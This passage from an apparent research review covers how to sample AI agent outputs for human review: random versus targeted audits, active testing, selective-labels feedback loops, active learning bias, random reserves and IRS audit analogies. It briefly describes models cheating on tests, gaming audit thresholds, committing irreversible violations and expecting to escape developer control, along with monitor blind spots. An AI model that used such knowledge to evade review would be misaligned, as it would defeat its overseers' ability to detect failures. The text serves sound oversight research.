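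Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked every answer that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Random audits worked about as well per audit, and they have no threshold for models to stay below. Under the targeted rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, much as taxpayers' reported incomes cluster around points where the tax rate changes. The researchers call this a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate.

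More encouragingly, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found in simulations that randomly checking a few claims in agents' stated reasons kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did. The deterrence formula would predict misconduct to stop sharply at a certain audit rate, but the simulations showed no such threshold. The paper attributes most of the benefit to agents having to make claims that someone could check.

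### Many small violations and a single large one

Suppose each violation has an independent chance *p* of review, and reviewers recognise every violation they read. Then the chance of catching at least one of *k* violations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Violations | 1% reviewed | 2% reviewed | 5% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 150 | 78% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

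Random review is good at exposing habits. If an agent regularly cheats on its tests, a 2% review rate will almost certainly reveal it within a few hundred cases, even if the violations come from different copies of the model. Because the copies share the same parameters, one caught violation is evidence about all of them, whereas catching one dishonest employee is little evidence about the others. The developer can also retrain all the copies together.

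A model can still do considerable harm before it is first caught. At a 2% review rate, an average of 49 violations go unread before a reviewer sees one. A model that committed one violation a week would continue for about a year, on average, before being caught.

For a single violation that does irreversible harm, a 2% chance of review offers almost no protection, and an offline review would come too late to prevent the harm. A penalty such as retraining wouldn't deter a model that expected a successful violation to put it beyond its developer's control, and would do little to deter one that expected its developer to replace it soon. If the gain from a violation is 30 and the gap between reward and penalty is 20, the formula gives a required audit probability of 150%, so even reviewing every output wouldn't deter the violation.

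The overseer has to prevent such violations directly, by denying the model access or requiring approval before it acts. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 outputs are commands that could do irreversible harm. The overseer can review all 100 before they run and spread the other 100 reviews at random over the remaining 9,900 outputs. The chance of reviewing an ordinary violation then falls from 2% to about 1%, so the gap needed to deter it roughly doubles, from 50 times the gain to about 100 times.

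## Whether chosen samples beat random ones in experiments

Choosing which outputs to review is worthwhile only if the chosen reviews are more useful than the same number of random ones. Researchers have tested this mainly for measuring model performance and for training models on preferences. Choosing usually helps with measurement, saving between a few percent and about a third of the labels. The results for training are mixed.

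### How much there is to gain

Suppose an overseer has 30 reviews to measure the average score on two equally important tasks. The scores have a variance of 4 on one task and 1 on the other. With 15 reviews per task, the expected total squared error is 4/15 + 1/15, or 0.33. Neyman's rule assigns 20 reviews to the more variable task and 10 to the other, which gives 4/20 + 1/10, or 0.30. Even with a fourfold difference in variance, the best allocation reduces the expected total squared error by only 10% compared with an even split.

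For any number of equally important tasks with equal review costs,

(squared error with equal shares) / (squared error with the best shares) = 1 + CV²,

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the tasks' standard deviations, meaning their spread divided by their average. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, so a method that lowers it by 10% needs about 10% fewer reviews for the same precision.

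The running example leaves more room for improvement because its groups' failure rates differ by a factor of up to 300. Neyman's rule needs 200 reviews to match 470 uniform ones, or 57% fewer. But that calculation assumes the overseer already knows roughly how the groups differ. In an experiment, the method has to estimate those differences from a surrogate model or the first few labels.

### Estimating how well a model performs

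Berrada and colleagues compared active testing with uniform sampling on four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech and judging whether a film review is positive. The target models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 70 billion parameters, and the pools held 2,200 to 10,000 texts. As the surrogate, the researchers used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never retrained it. With budgets of 1 to 400 labels, active testing lowered the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32%, which makes the error itself about 18% smaller.

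A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for the 70-billion-parameter target, even when the researchers chose the texts without first running the target on the whole pool. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still usually beat uniform sampling, but not in the most difficult setting.

Active testing performed poorly when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 texts with the highest loss had the wrong label. Active testing probably did poorly because both copies of the model were confident of the right answer, so it rarely drew these texts and gave them a large weight when it did. A wrong label then added a huge loss to the estimate. Removing the 136 texts with the highest loss solved the problem.

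The 32% figure compares median squared errors over repeated runs, which can be misleading when failures are rare because the median hides occasional very bad estimates. In the running example, top-score review with 20 checks of the low group has a median squared error about 27% lower than that of uniform sampling. But its mean squared error is about 9% higher, because on 2% of days a single failure counts as 400.

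In tests by Liu and colleagues, LURE, the estimator Berrada and colleagues had used, did no better than uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues adapted it in two ways to four benchmarks where models write out an answer instead of picking a category, but in both versions a few heavily weighted answers dominated the estimate. The change of task may explain the different result, but so may their use of the mean, since Berrada and colleagues had used the median.

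Their own method, which groups questions and approximates Neyman's rule, did beat uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Redux) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| Harder reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
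| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| Questions about images (MMBench) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

A further test by Liu and colleagues on MMLU-Redux separated the effect of the groups from the effect of the allocation. Allocating labels in proportion to group size lowered the mean squared error by 9% compared with uniform sampling. The approximate version of Neyman's rule lowered it by 16%, and the exact version, which requires the true standard deviations, by 17%. The approximate version therefore achieved nearly all the improvement possible with those groups, and a larger one would require better groups. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and check, which is rarely true of an agent's transcript.

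### What counts as the baseline

A large saving may come from using AI ratings at all, rather than from choosing which cases to check. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in 1,073 comparisons. The cheap rater was a small model, Gemma 3, and the expensive rating came from ten votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone needed. But random selection at the best fixed rate also did much better than the expensive rater alone, and choosing cases added a fairly small further gain.

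To make the cases differ more, the researchers kept only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty. Active selection then had a clearer lead over random selection. On a question-answering task with human labels, the lead was again small. A rule based on the cheap rater's actual errors often did much better, so inaccurate uncertainty estimates partly explain the small lead.

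Setting up the method also uses labels. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data to learn from, they sent the first 200 cases to the expensive rater before they began choosing which cases to send. For the overseer in the running example, that would be a whole day's budget.

### Rectification difficulty

The method of Ye and colleagues for dividing human labels among tasks depends on each task's rectification difficulty, which is the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If *y* is a person's answer and *f* the AI's prediction, the difficulty is

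*A* = min Var(*y* − λ*f*),

where the minimum is over values of λ between 0 and 1. A task is easy in this sense if people mostly give the same answer, or if the AI predicts well how their answers vary. A constant bias in the AI's predictions doesn't make a task harder.

With *n* human labels and plentiful AI predictions, the estimate for a task has a variance of about *A*/*n*. The best number of labels is therefore proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance and *c* is the cost of a label. Since *A* is unknown, the method first collects three labels per task to estimate it. It then adds labels one at a time, each to the task where it should reduce the weighted error most for its cost. Tasks with few labels get a bonus, because a chance run of similar answers can make them look easier than they are.

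In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method needed 18% to 22.7% fewer labels to match the error of uniform allocation with 1,000 to 2,000 labels. The researchers also tested it on 68 questions from a real survey of more than 2,000 people, using GPT-4.1-mini to predict each person's answers from their profile. In that test, the method needed only 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels at budgets of 2,000 or more. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, uniform allocation was more accurate.

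Part of the reason is that the survey questions differed less in difficulty. On the survey, uniform allocation had about 10% more squared error than an allocation based on the true difficulties, compared with about 36% in the simulation, so no method could have improved on it much. When Ye and colleagues constructed cases in which importance, cost and difficulty all varied, their method's squared error was up to 40% lower than that of uniform allocation. This is relevant to AI oversight, where some failures may do far more harm than others and some reviews may take far longer.

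The method also made mistakes while learning, mainly on the 25 yes-or-no questions. If the early answers to a question were nearly all the same, the method estimated a low variance and collected few further labels, even though its estimate was still poor. Rare failures would make this much worse. In the running example, the first 24 reviews of the middle group would include no failures about 62% of the time, and an overseer who relied only on these reviews would then estimate a variance of zero. Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus for uncertainty, or a less extreme estimate of the variance, reduced the problem.

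### Choosing answers to compare

The clearest negative result comes from training on preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. In the online version used here, the model keeps writing new answers as it learns. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, using labels from several AI judges, including models from the GPT-5 family.

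Oh and colleagues compared an active method of choosing pairs of answers with choosing them at random, using the same number of labels. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. The researchers measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, and whether its scores on seven general benchmarks changed. Active choice gave no consistent advantage, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random choice.

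The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. The table shows the average change in its benchmark scores, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Judge | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |

The large spread under random choice comes from a few runs that collapsed. A developer might accept slower training to avoid such collapses, but the advantage was much smaller with the stronger models. With GPT-5-mini as the judge for harmlessness, active choice preserved general abilities better on every model tested, but random choice won more comparisons.

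This is evidence against only one selection rule. The rule favours pairs with a large predicted difference in reward, and these comparisons are often uninformative because the model already predicts their result.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take nearly the opposite approach. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference in reward between two answers and choose the pair for which

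(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|

is largest. Suppose the estimated difference is 2 ± 1.5 for pair A and 0.1 ± 0.8 for pair B. The interval for A is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the better answer is already clear. A scores −0.5 and B scores 0.7, so the method asks about B.

This can save many labels if only a few comparisons are close. Suppose there are 20 unrelated kinds of comparison, and the true difference in reward is 1 for 19 of them and 0.1 for the other. According to Zhao and Jun's analysis, a rule based only on interval width needs on the order of 20/0.1², or 2,000, labels to identify every winner. Their rule needs on the order of 20 + 1/0.1², or 120. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the two rules scale, not exact label counts.

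Zhao and Jun tested the method on human preferences from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with random choice and four other active methods, averaging over 50 runs. Their reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. It also picked better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals for this advantage included zero.

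Of the other active methods, D-optimal design improved quickly at first but little after that, while picking the closest comparisons started slowly and caught up later. In a separate simulation, picking the closest comparisons did much worse than random choice because it repeatedly selected similar pairs, which yielded little information about the rest.

### From a better reward model to a better AI model

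Zhao and Jun measured success at an earlier stage than Oh and colleagues did. Zhao and Jun trained only a simple reward model, a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. This is close to the setting the theory assumes. Oh and colleagues trained the language model that writes the answers. An improvement in a reward model may disappear once a developer uses that model to train another.

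Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran experiments on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or spin a pen. A program compared pairs of movements according to a known reward, and each method could use 60 comparisons. The researchers tested five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, each with random and with chosen comparisons. Expected information gain was the only selection rule that matched or beat random choice with all five. Choosing by entropy or by disagreement between models did worse than random in some cases.

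Zhou and Biyik used the actively trained reward models to train controllers, which all performed similarly and were as good as controllers trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Differences in how well the reward models predicted preferences therefore had little effect on the controllers' behaviour. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of people who wanted different things.

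In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), choosing well made a bigger difference to the final model. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems without giving them most of the answers. For each problem, the model wrote several solutions, and training rewarded those that agreed with the majority. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, because training kept reinforcing the model's mistakes. The researchers asked on which problems a correct answer would help most.

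Suppose five of eight solutions give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. The majority vote rewards the wrong solutions and penalizes the right ones, which reverses the training signal. If all eight solutions are wrong, the correct signal is zero, because training compares the solutions with one another. The error in the signal is then only half as large by Wang and colleagues' measure. A label is therefore more useful on a problem the model sometimes solves than on one it never solves.

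Training worked better with labels on the problems with the largest errors than with labels on random problems, which didn't prevent the collapse. But calculating the size of an error requires the correct answer, so this comparison shows only what an ideal selection rule could achieve. The practical method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to predict which majority votes are wrong and how harmful the mistakes are. With labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat TTRL, which trains on majority votes alone. That result doesn't separate the benefit of choosing labels well from the benefit of having them.

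### When selection is worth its cost

These experiments most clearly support choosing samples for measurement, when cases differ a lot and a surrogate can predict the differences. In training, the choice also changes what the model learns from, so a rule that favors unusual or difficult cases may lose the broad coverage that random sampling provides by default.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how long each label takes. If AI judges provide labels in seconds, making each cycle 20 times slower is a serious disadvantage. But if a random cycle took one minute, an active one would take about 20, which is less than the 24 to 36 minutes that Singh and colleagues observed for one human review. The average saving in Liu and colleagues' tests was 23%, which, applied to the 200 daily reviews, would free 18 to 28 hours of reviewers' time a day.

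Zhou and Biyik also reduced the computation by tracking uncertainty in 200 numbers instead of across the whole reward model, and by updating it after each comparison without going back over the old ones. Training was about five times as fast as with a group of separate models, and over 40 times as fast as with the slowest method they tested.

### The gap for rare, serious failures

None of these experiments tests whether reviewing chosen samples works better than reviewing random ones for measuring or catching rare, serious failures of AI agents. They use classification, exam questions, surveys, preferences between answers and simulated control tasks. Lee and colleagues came closer in their work on Bayesian red teaming, because they counted the failures each method found, but a classifier judged the replies and the testers chose the prompts.

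The benchmark results could understate or overstate how much choosing samples would help an overseer. Rare failures may be concentrated in a few kinds of task, which would leave more room to improve on random sampling than a benchmark does. But a surrogate needs examples of failures to learn from, and finding 30 by random sampling in the running example would take about 3,900 reviews, or almost 20 days' budget. The overseer could find them faster by reviewing flagged outputs, but the surrogate would then learn mostly about failures that the monitor already detects.

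Such an experiment would also take a lot of work. To calculate each method's error, researchers need the correct verdict on every output in the pool, or at least a very precise estimate of the failure rate. Benchmarks already include the correct verdicts, but reviewing all 10,000 outputs in the running example would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours at the pace Singh and colleagues observed.

A cheaper test would hide a known number of synthetic failures among ordinary transcripts and give each selection rule a budget of 200 reviews. Once they had the verdicts, researchers could repeat the draw thousands of times and report the mean and median error, along with the number of serious failures each rule caught. The synthetic failures would have to be realistic, or the surrogate could learn to recognise the planted transcripts instead of the misconduct.

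## Errors in the prior or the monitor

Most ways of choosing reviews depend on a model of where the failures are, such as the monitor's scores, a surrogate model or the overseer's prior. That model can be wrong even if nobody is trying to evade review. For example, the developer may have released a new tool since training the monitor. The overseer uses the same model to choose the reviews and to interpret the verdicts, so a mistake in it can distort both.

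### Failures that never get a verdict

An overseer learns whether an output is a failure only if someone reviews it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people whom judges thought safe to release. In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients go on to have the definitive test, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts.

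In AI oversight, selective labels can create a feedback loop. If the monitor gives low scores to a certain kind of failure, nobody reviews those outputs. The developer then retrains the monitor on verdicts that include no such failures, and the new monitor gives them low scores too.

The existing verdicts do not reveal the problem. In the running example, if the low group contained 800 failures instead of eight, reviewers would find exactly the same failures in the high and middle groups, but the monitor would have put only 3.5% of all failures in the high group instead of 39%.

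*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated such a loop in lending, where a lender sees repayments only from applicants it approves. In one simulation, a group made up 15% of applicants, but the starting data included nobody from that group who had repaid a loan. The lender never approved anyone from the group, however often it retrained its model. The table shows the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one.

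| Starting data | AUC on observed outcomes | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| No good borrowers from one group | 0.811 | 0.660 |

The lender with the worse model measured higher accuracy. In another simulation, a single change to the approval threshold at the start permanently excluded the group. Similarly, an overseer might raise the monitor's threshold during a busy month to save reviewers' time. If the developer then retrained the monitor on that month's verdicts, some kinds of failure could stay below the threshold afterwards.

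*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) studies software that decides where to send police. In the paper's model, the software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are, because it learns from the crimes those officers observe. Crimes reported by residents reduce this effect but don't remove it. An AI company that relies on employees to report strange behaviour may likewise weaken a feedback loop in its monitoring without ending it.

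The way an overseer records failures can also cause a loop. Suppose two types of task each fail 10% of the time, and the first few reviews happen to find two failures in type A and one in type B. If the overseer sends the next 200 reviews to type A because it has more recorded failures, the count becomes about 22 to 1, which seems to confirm the choice. Dividing each count by the number of reviews of that type would correct this. Ensign and colleagues likewise stop the loop in their model by changing the data that the software learns from.

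Selective labels also make it hard to test a replacement for the monitor. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. If a new monitor could catch failures that the old one always missed, a test on the old verdicts would not show this improvement, because those verdicts include no such failures.

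*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail when only selected cases are labeled, even if the data record everything that influenced the selection. Weighting, for example, can't supply the missing verdicts. The paper suggests using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some missing labels. That works if the experts are right, but a monitor with a blind spot can be consistently wrong about the same kind of output.

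### Giving up on a type of task too early

A loop can start even if the first reviews are a fair random sample. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves this for a learner that sees outcomes only for cases it predicts to be above some cutoff. In the proof, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest. If its true value is only slightly above the cutoff, a small starting sample may put the estimate below it. The learner then stops seeing outcomes for these cases, and nothing it learns about other cases can correct the estimate.

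Suppose an overseer reviews a type of task only if its estimated failure rate is above 1%, and a new tool's true rate is 3%. The first 30 reviews have a 40% chance of finding no failures. If the overseer accepts the resulting estimate of zero, they will never review the tool again. If the tool's true rate were 30%, that chance would be about 1 in 44,000. A starting sample like this protects against large errors much better than against small ones.

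Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate. After 30 reviews without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the tool's failure rate is below 9.5%. Lowering this limit to below 1% would take 299 reviews without a failure, and the overseer would almost certainly find a failure before then.

Like experimental design, this works only if the overseer or the surrogate recognises the new outputs as a separate type. Random review doesn't depend on that. An older method called "apple tasting" randomly overrides some of the decisions not to look. But Jiang and colleagues report that a later study of spam filtering found this worked less well than following the model, so random exploration isn't always worthwhile.

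### Active learning bias

Carefully chosen reviews can also lead to worse predictions than randomly chosen ones if the surrogate has the wrong form. This extra error is called active learning bias.

Suppose reviewers score the severity of faults from 0 to 10, and the overseer wants to predict severity from task length. All lengths are equally common. The true average severity rises slowly with length at first and then steeply, but the surrogate is a straight line. The table compares random sampling with the D-optimal design for a straight line, which puts half of the reviews on the shortest tasks and half on the longest. Both use a very large number of reviews.

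| Task length | True average severity | Line from reviews at both ends | Line from random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Longest | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Average over all tasks | 3.3 | 5 | 3.3 |

Neither line fits well, but the line from the supposedly optimal design has six times the mean squared error of the other and overstates the average severity by half. More reviews at the two ends would only make the overseer more confident in that line, whereas random reviews lead to the best line that the surrogate can represent.

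In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) reported what they believed was the first explicit study of this bias in Bayesian adaptive design. They chose each observation to maximize expected information gain. In their first experiments, the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model could represent it, adaptive design reduced prediction error faster than random sampling, and both approached the lowest possible error. When the model allowed only a straight line, adaptive design ended with a larger error than random sampling. The bias tended to grow with the gap between the true curve and the best available line.

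A second set of experiments simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, as the model assumed, adaptive design again learned faster. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive design ended up making worse predictions than random sampling.

Sloman and colleagues also found that assuming ten times as much noise in the observations almost eliminated the bias in the straight-line experiments. This assumption could have helped by changing which observations the method chose, but the bias fell by nearly as much when they kept the original choices. The improvement therefore came mainly from interpreting the data more cautiously. However, an overseer who assumes more noise learns less from each review, even if the surrogate was right. All of this evidence comes from simulations,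 so it shows that the bias can occur but not how large it would be with real reviews.

### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by separating two errors. Let *m* be the best prediction that the model can make minus the truth, and let *e* be the current prediction minus that best prediction. The squared error is then

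(*m* + *e*)² = *m*² + *e*² + 2*me*.

Suppose a type of task fails 10% of the time, but the best prediction the surrogate can make is 6%, so *m* is −4 percentage points. If the surrogate currently predicts 4%, *e* is −2 and the total error is 6 points. If it currently predicts 8%, *e* is +2 and the total error is 2 points. Tang and colleagues call a sample de-amplifying if it makes the two errors offset each other.

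Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error over the cases of interest. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio between a kind of case's share of those cases and its share of the sample. In the running example, the low group makes up 80% of the pool. If it gets 10% of the reviews, the ratio is 8. If it gets none, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The proof assumes that every case has some chance of selection, that outcomes have known bounds, and that the learner picks the best-fitting of a finite set of models. They don't know how close the limit is to the actual error.

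Their selection rule multiplies three scores for each candidate:

- Informativeness is the candidate's expected information gain.
- Representativeness is higher if adding the candidate would make the sample more like the target population.
- The de-amplification score can't be exact, because the truth is unknown. The method therefore trains a second model to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first, and favours candidates on which the two differ most.

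In three simulated problems with a wrong model, this rule had the lowest prediction error, beating random sampling, standard Bayesian design and a version without the de-amplification score. The problems were fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the last two, the rule's samples were the least representative, so representativeness can't explain its success there. An overseer using the rule would have to tune the weight of each score, and the researchers found no automatic way to do so.

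*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) prepares for the worst case instead. It treats design as a game in which the experimenter chooses how to sample, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true process that makes the results least informative. That process can differ from the experimenter's model only by up to a fixed amount, because otherwise the opponent could make every experiment useless.

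The solution changes how the experimenter updates their beliefs. In place of Bayes' rule, they use

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α,

where α is between 0 and 1 and is lower for a larger budget. Suppose a failure is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, and the overseer considers them equally probable at first. After seeing a failure, an overseer using Bayes' rule would put 90% on the first hypothesis. With an α of 0.5, the ratio of 9 shrinks to 3, and they would put only 75% on it. The rule for choosing designs changes too, and for values of α near 1 it subtracts a penalty from designs whose information gain is unpredictable.

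The table shows the typical error in two simulated problems, fitting a straight line and running an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options. In both, the real data were more variable than the model assumed. In each row, the experimenter uses the same α to choose the design and to update beliefs.

| α | Straight line, random design | Straight line, best design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, best design |
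|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Caution reduced the error by about a third in the A/B test but by only 4% in the straight-line problem, where standard design was already far better than random. Too much caution can increase the error, as the last row shows for the A/B test, and the experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data.

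Neither result makes this method a reliable defence against blind spots. In an A/B test with 100 subjects, the standard design gave 41 the first option, while the robust design gave it to none when α was 0.147 or lower. This lowered the error on average, but an overseer who dropped a group of outputs in the same way would restart the selective labels loop. A limit on distance from the model that allows for modest errors may also rule out a blind spot. A failure rate of 10% where the overseer expects 0.1% is about 16 times as far from the model as a rate of 40% where they expect 30%, by the measure of distance that Abdulsamad and colleagues use.

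### Reserving some reviews for random sampling

The simplest protection is the one that Farquhar and colleagues suggest, which reserves some reviews for uniform random draws and leaves the rest to the overseer's preferred rule. Let *t*ᵢ be the chance that the preferred rule selects output *i*, and *r* the chance that the random draw does. If the two draws are independent, the inclusion probability is

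*π*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + (1 − *t*ᵢ)*r*.

This is at least *r*, so the weight 1/*π*ᵢ is at most 1/*r*. With 20 random reviews from 10,000 outputs, *r* is 0.2% and the largest possible weight is 500, compared with 50 if all 200 reviews were random. In general, if a share *ε* of the reviews is random, each weight is at most 1/*ε* times the weight under uniform sampling. Reserving that share for random reviews also keeps the ratio in Tang and colleagues' theorem at or below 1/*ε*.

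The cap matters when the surrogate is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives an output a one-in-a-million chance of selection, and that output is selected and found to be a failure. In a pool of 10,000, the reserve would limit that verdict's weight to 500 failures, or five percentage points, instead of a million failures. That is still a large jump. One day's estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, but averaging over 15 days would reduce the standard error to about 0.4.

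The table shows what different shares would achieve if the remaining reviews went to the most suspicious outputs. The unknown failure affects 1% of outputs. The monitor never flags it, but reviewers would recognise it.

| Random reviews a day | Largest weight relative to uniform sampling | Chance of exposing the unknown failure in a day | Days until that chance reaches 95% | Known failures caught a day |
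|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | About 0% | Never | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 30 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 18% | 15 | 31.7 |
| 50 | 4 | 39% | 6 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 63% | 3 | 30.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 87% | 2 | 1.5 |

Reviewers miss few known failures because of the reserve, since it replaces the targeted reviews that find the fewest. They would miss more if the monitor flagged enough real failures to fill the whole budget.

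With 20 random reviews a day, finding the first case still takes five days on average, during which the model produces about 500 of these failures. At the same review rate, the 30,000 random reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure would take 1,500 days. The reserve therefore protects well against common failures the monitor misses, but poorly against rare ones.

Chien and colleagues warn that random exploration can be unethical in areas such as lending and medicine, where it may lead to loans people can't repay or tests they don't need. This objection is weaker in AI oversight, because reviewing an output doesn't require releasing it. The main drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and, if the outputs contain personal conversations, the loss of privacy.

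### Random and targeted tax audits

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both the agency's random research audits and its risk-targeted audits. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, so they knew the result of every audit a method might choose. Each method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year, and the results arrived a year later.

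They designed a method called adaptive bin sampling, which sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, chooses bins with higher predictions more often, and picks a return at random from the chosen bin. The average underpayment can be estimated without bias because every return has a known chance of selection. The method can also guarantee each bin a minimum chance of selection, which limits the weights in the same way as a random reserve. The table compares it with simpler methods.

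| How the method selects audits and estimates the average | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
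| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, less variable setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Making 10% of the audits random reduced the model's bias by more than half, but it also reduced the tax recovered by about 5%. The model's typical error, which combines bias and variation, was about 10%, the lowest in the table. But nothing guarantees that a model's bias will stay small when conditions change. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without such a guarantee unacceptable for many public uses, and would accept the extra variation of adaptive bin sampling to get that guarantee.

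Auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most tax, so wrong predictions didn't trap that method in a loop of poor audits. More than a third of its audits found little or no unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the method's errors and the changing mix of returns made it explore by accident, but they caution that this might not be enough in a larger population. Accidental exploration would also be less useful to an overseer looking for rare failures that the monitor consistently scores low.

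The IRS has since changed its research audits. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency audited about 45,000 returns for the programme's first sample, for tax year 2001, but only 4,000 for 2021. The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources. It now uses AI models to divide the sample into two parts:

- For 1,500 audits, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of underpayment, then draws at random within each group. Every return has a chance of selection.
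- For the other 2,500, it selects from the remaining returns those most likely to lead to a large change in tax.

When a backlog from the COVID-19 pandemic forced the IRS to cut the sample for 2020, it dropped the 2,500 targeted audits and kept the 1,500 random ones. An overseer under pressure might be tempted to drop the random reviews instead, because they catch so few failures.

The smaller sample has made some estimates less certain. GAO found that the research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year claiming a tax credit for low earners, but now include fewer than 500. With a fifth as many returns, a simple random sample would have a standard error more than twice as large. To compensate, IRS officials are looking for ways to combine the research audits with the targeted enforcement audits. Doing so would reintroduce the selection problem unless they can correct for how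 the agency chose the enforcement cases.

The tax gap estimates are important enough that the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* warns about the effects of publishing them late. The last projection was $696 billion for 2022, based partly on a statistical sample of audits. But nobody has shown that the new way of choosing the sample works better than the old one. The IRS adopted the new method before finishing an evaluation, and in May 2025 its work on a process for validating the AI models was on hold. GAO expects it could take years of results to tell whether the models rank risks correctly.

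## Models that respond to the review rule

A monitor with a fixed blind spot misses the same kind of failure until someone notices and repairs it. A strategic model is a harder problem because its failures can move when the review rule changes. The overseer estimates failure rates for the three groups from past reviews, which show how the model behaved under the old rule. Most ways of choosing reviews assume that these rates will hold for the next pool. That assumption fails for a strategic model because the rule itself helps determine where the failures are.

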